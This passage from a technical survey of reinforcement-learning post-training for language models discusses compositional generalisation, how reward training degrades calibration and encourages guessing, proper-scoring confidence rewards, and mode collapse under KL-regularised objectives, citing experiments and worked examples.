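Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The model first learned from demonstrations that removed one component at a time. Before GRPO, it rarely solved problems that were too long for that method, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. In seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

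The length limit partly creates the result in both experiments, since the starting models might have solved the same problems with known steps under a higher limit. The shortcuts still had to come from reinforcement learning, and reweighting can build them. Suppose a solution needs three shortcuts and the base model takes each with probability 1%. It finds the whole solution once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems that need only one shortcut raises each probability to 50%, the model solves the harder problem 12.5% of the time. Training has changed only the odds of individual steps, but the model now finds a solution that sampling the base model would almost never produce.

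Whether a combination of known steps counts as new is partly a matter of definition, and experiments have given conflicting results on when reward training can teach a model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of string functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine pairs it had never seen combined, and to chain more than two functions. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions taught it to do this. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry, with training on combined tasks also improving the separate skills.

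Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems with three to five linked parts only if SFT had included problems with two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The difference may be due to how often the model earned a reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning on problems with three parts, which a model that has never linked two will almost always fail. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on combinations had brought a model's accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.

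Pretraining also determines which combinations reward training can produce. In the letter-rewriting experiment, shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining text contained several reductions in a row, not the same number scattered through it. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could extend arithmetic to a new kind of story when such stories made up 1% of the pretraining data, even though those examples used only the simplest arithmetic, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

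There is less evidence that reinforcement learning produces strategies not built from familiar parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, training improved the skills it targeted, but in most settings accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of strategy. The training runs were short by current standards, so this result is better evidence about the limits of that setup than about the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

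## What happens to calibration and variety of answers

Training on rewards often makes a language model overconfident and its answers less varied, even when its accuracy rises and it retains its knowledge. A base model might give two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, reflecting how likely each is to be right. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.99 and 0.01, the model still ranks the same answer first, but its probabilities no longer reflect how uncertain that answer is.

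### Why next-token prediction favours calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Next-token training encourages this because its loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model that is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence could lower its loss by becoming less confident on them, without learning anything about which answers are right.

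This argument applies directly to a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. It applies less obviously to free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, using another language model where simple text matching would not work. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group's answer was right.

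More than 650 calibration evaluations tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, so a model can know few facts and still have reliable probabilities.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when one kind of adjustment can't lower its loss. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer, depending on how confident the model is. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining will already have made such adjustments if they are easy to learn. Making them requires a good estimate, before the model's first word, of which answers it is likely to give, but doesn't require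 identifying the right one.

Reasoning step by step removes that condition, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when many samples disagreed with it. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on harder ones. Part of the underconfidence comes from the measure, which compares the agreement among samples with the accuracy of their most common answer.

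### Calibration after fine-tuning

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites early public evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. The paper also reviews reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and finds no calibration results in any of them. Evidence about current commercial models is therefore scarce.

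Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral-7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, since SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. This comparison covers one model family, but the tuned models they tested from other families were also typically overconfident when they were miscalibrated.

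Miscalibration is commonly measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an error of 25.2% on medical questions for a Llama-3.1-8B model tuned with SFT and DPO. Correcting the tuned model's confidence using a pretrained model's confidence reduced the error to 5.4%. The same method reduced GPT-4o's error from 21.2% to 7.0%. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. After correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every test. Fine-tuning apparently preserves much of the information about which answers are doubtful, but distorts the scale of the confidence scores.

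Rewarding right answers can produce overconfidence even when training works perfectly. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and its first choice is right on 70% of them and its second choice on the other 30%. A calibrated model would give these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a sampled answer would be right 58% of the time. Always giving the first choice would be right 70% of the time, so it would earn more reward. The table applies the KL-regularised solution to this example, with the calibrated model as the reference.

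| β | Confidence in first choice | Accuracy of first choice | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 1 | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 70% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 70% | 70% |

Single-attempt accuracy rises by 12 points, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one optimizes accuracy instead of a proper scoring rule, so we should expect the model to be overconfident.

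### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

When a benchmark gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing can only raise a model's score. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), note that most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who optimise for benchmark scores also encourage confident guessing.

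Reinforcement learning creates the same incentive. If a model answers "I don't know" three times and guesses correctly once, the guess has a positive advantage and each "I don't know" has a negative one. If the guess is wrong, every reward is zero and nothing changes. These updates can therefore lower the probability of abstaining but never raise it.

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

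### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another approach asks the model to state its confidence and rewards it for being accurate. Damani and colleagues (2025) introduced a reward called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$, which is highest at $q = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. At the best $q$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

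Not every proper scoring rule works here. With logarithmic loss as the penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.19 for answering honestly, but zero for giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$, which is never negative.

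*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some published confidence rewards are not proper. One uses the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. If it used a single right-or-wrong outcome instead of the smoothed measure, the best strategy would be to state 100% confidence whenever the chance of being right was above half. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, but takes into account the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

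These rewards train a model's stated confidence. Under RLCR, a model can correctly state 60% confidence and still give the same answer in all 50 samples, so its sampled answers would remain overconfident by Nakkiran and colleagues' measure. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward that acts on the probabilities the model gives to its answers. The model samples an option $a$ and receives $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not, and $p_a$ is the probability the model gave it. At a probability of 0.9, a right answer receives 0.1 and a wrong one receives -0.9. The expected rewards are all zero when each option's probability equals how often it is right, so training stops pushing the model towards certainty.

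The choice of training examples also matters. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, all of which were false. The sparse reward depended only on whether the counterexample broke the claim's conclusion, apart from a penalty for unreadable answers. The dense reward also gave partial credit for satisfying the claim's conditions. After training, the researchers tested whether the model could recognise 347 true theorems, using either prompts in the training style or a direct true-or-false question.

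| Training | Counterexamples found | True theorems recognised, training-style prompt | True theorems recognised, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| SFT | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| SFT, then dense reward | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| SFT, then sparse reward | 50% | 65% | 84% |

After SFT, the model no longer accepted true theorems under the training-style prompt, so training with a proper scoring rule doesn't protect calibration outside the training data. If every training example is false, treating every claim as false matches the training frequencies. Reinforcement learning reversed the damage, even though it also used only false claims. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the dense and sparse rewards to partial credit. The dense reward, unlike the sparse one, also subtracted 0.3 when the model gave up on finding a counterexample, which could have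 made it less likely to accept true theorems.

### How far variety falls

Concentration matters even when every answer is right. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built five sets of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a program. A checker identifies which solution a response uses, so a new wording doesn't count as a new solution. If $q_s$ is the share of correct responses that use solution $s$, their measure of variety is

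$$1-\sum_s q_s^2$$

which is the probability that two correct responses use different solutions. It is 0.5 for an even split between two solutions and 0.28 for a 5:1 split. Unlike pass@k, it does not rise merely because a model is right more often.

After training Qwen2.5-3B with each of three reinforcement-learning methods on each of the five sets, the variety of its answers had fallen in 14 of the 15 cases. On the programming set, the number of test problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 before training to 22 in the worst case.

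Leading commercial models also give answers with little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, answered each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but there were only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. The 512 answers sampled for each programming problem contained between one and four different solutions, although several hundred were possible on average. These results do not show how much variety fine-tuning removed, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no base version of the model for comparison.

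### When concentration is the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that low variety is often what the training objective asks for. Under the KL-regularised solution, the ratio of two answers' probabilities satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

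The ratio between the probabilities of two answers therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.001 makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely. People might regard both answers as excellent, but the optimal model would practically never give the one with the slightly lower reward.

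If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and they keep the probability ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$, like the 5:1 ratio between the two right answers in the three-answer example. Lowering $\beta$ takes probability from wrong answers but never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. So if the base model strongly favours one correct solution, nearly always giving that solution is optimal under the training objective.

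When rewards and base probabilities both differ, $\beta$ determines which answer is more likely after training. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1, and made the lower-reward answer about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The equation predicts that the higher-reward answer becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

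They propose changing the rewards to compensate for the base model's preferences. Their method, MARA, picks the good response $z$ that is most likely under the reference, and gives every response $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the example with a wrong answer A and right answers B and C, MARA at $\beta = 0.5$ raises C's reward from 1 to 1.80. This changes the solution's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13 to 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. At $\beta = 0.001$, a bonus of 0.0016 would make B and C equally likely.

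GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the increase to 4.62 is much larger than the noise, and a measure based on differences in meaning did not improve. MARA also has a drawback: at its optimum, a clumsy response above the threshold is as likely as a natural one.

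### How training amplifies small differences

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of $\beta$ values, in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, in many runs the model gave both numbers about equally often.

This collapse goes further than the objective requires, so the training process must have contributed to it. Because the two numbers earned equal rewards, the optimal model would have kept the base model's ratio between them instead of eliminating one.

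Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. When a model maximises the expected reward by exact gradient steps on its scores for each answer, the ratio between answers $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $p$ is an answer's current probability and $A$ is its advantage. If two right answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster because the model samples it more often. This feedback is why B pulled further ahead of C when exact policy gradients were applied to the three-answer example.

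Real training makes the loss of variety worse because it uses a limited number of samples. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in a group of 16 responses only about 15% of the time. When it doesn't appear, nothing reinforces it, and reinforcing the other solutions makes it rarer still.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable when training maximises expected reward alone. They describe a KL penalty as only opposing collapse, but the penalised objective has a single optimum, which keeps equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as in the base model, so enough training should undo the collapse. In practice, a small $\beta$ pulls only weakly towards that optimum, and training may stop long before reaching it.

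One remedy is to divide each response's reward by the share of responses in the group that give the same answer. If 12 of 16 responses give B, 4 give C, and both answers earn a reward of 1, B's reward becomes 1.33 and C's becomes 4. In theory, each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward. In a simple grid game with four equally good goals, this method reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method works best with right-or-wrong rewards. With graded rewards, an answer half as good as the best gets half as much probability, so many mediocre answers could together get more probability than the good ones.

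d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding this to one reinforcement-learning method raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a standard variant of GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replaying solutions equally preserved more variety than replaying them in proportion to how often the model had found them. This suggests that the feedback from frequency to training is an important cause of the collapse. Replay can't help with a solution the model never finds.

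### Human raters and typical text

In RLHF, human taste may also concentrate answers. Suppose raters like familiar wording, so that the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for text that the reference model finds typical. The KL-regularised solution then becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is now the reward without the bonus. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, a 5:1 ratio between equally good answers becomes 25:1. A small preference for typical text, often called typicality bias, could therefore have a large effect when $\beta$ is small. This is a conditional argument, and its importance depends on how strong the bias is in real preference data. It can't explain collapse in the number experiment or on the five sets of checked problems, where programs gave the rewards.

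### What a KL penalty protects

Several researchers attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that GRPO implicitly minimises reverse KL to a target based on reward, which concentrates the model on one peak of that target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a reverse-KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty produced several. The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a loss that trains the model's relative preferences among the responses in each group to match their rewards. It scored 43.9% on a set of hard optimisation problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

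GX-Chen and colleagues reply that reverse KL forces a model to concentrate on one peak only when the model is too inflexible to represent several. A language model can represent several, so the result depends on whether the target distribution has several peaks. When several responses share the highest reward, the target that Li and colleagues describe includes them all. The better scores that Li and colleagues report may come from treating equally rewarded samples more evenly, which would help regardless of what caused the collapse.

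Forward KL does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit on how much probability a forward-KL penalty leaves for strategies other than the one with the highest reward. If the reference model gives the best strategy 30% probability, the others' rewards are at least 0.5 lower, and $\beta$ is 0.01, the others together keep at most 1.4%. Strategies with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference model under either forward or reverse KL.

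*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the reference model allows keeps some probability. This is true at the optimum, but that probability may be far too small to matter. In practice, the penalty protects variety only if the reference model's answers are already varied, differences in reward are small compared with $\beta$, and $\beta$ is large enough to counter the feedback from sampling. The penalty also limits overconfidence, as the two-choice example shows, but a $\beta$ large enough to keep confidence near 70% also prevents most of the gain in accuracy.

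The same pull holds back learning when the reference model rarely gives good answers. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that reverse-KL penalties keep models within the base model's range of solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues varied $\beta$ for Qwen2.5-0.5B, stronger penalties preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. Averaged over three problem sets, replay had a higher pass@8 than a KL penalty at the same level of variety. The penalty did better on the programming problems and on a planning task with ingredients, where the starting model's solutions were already varied.
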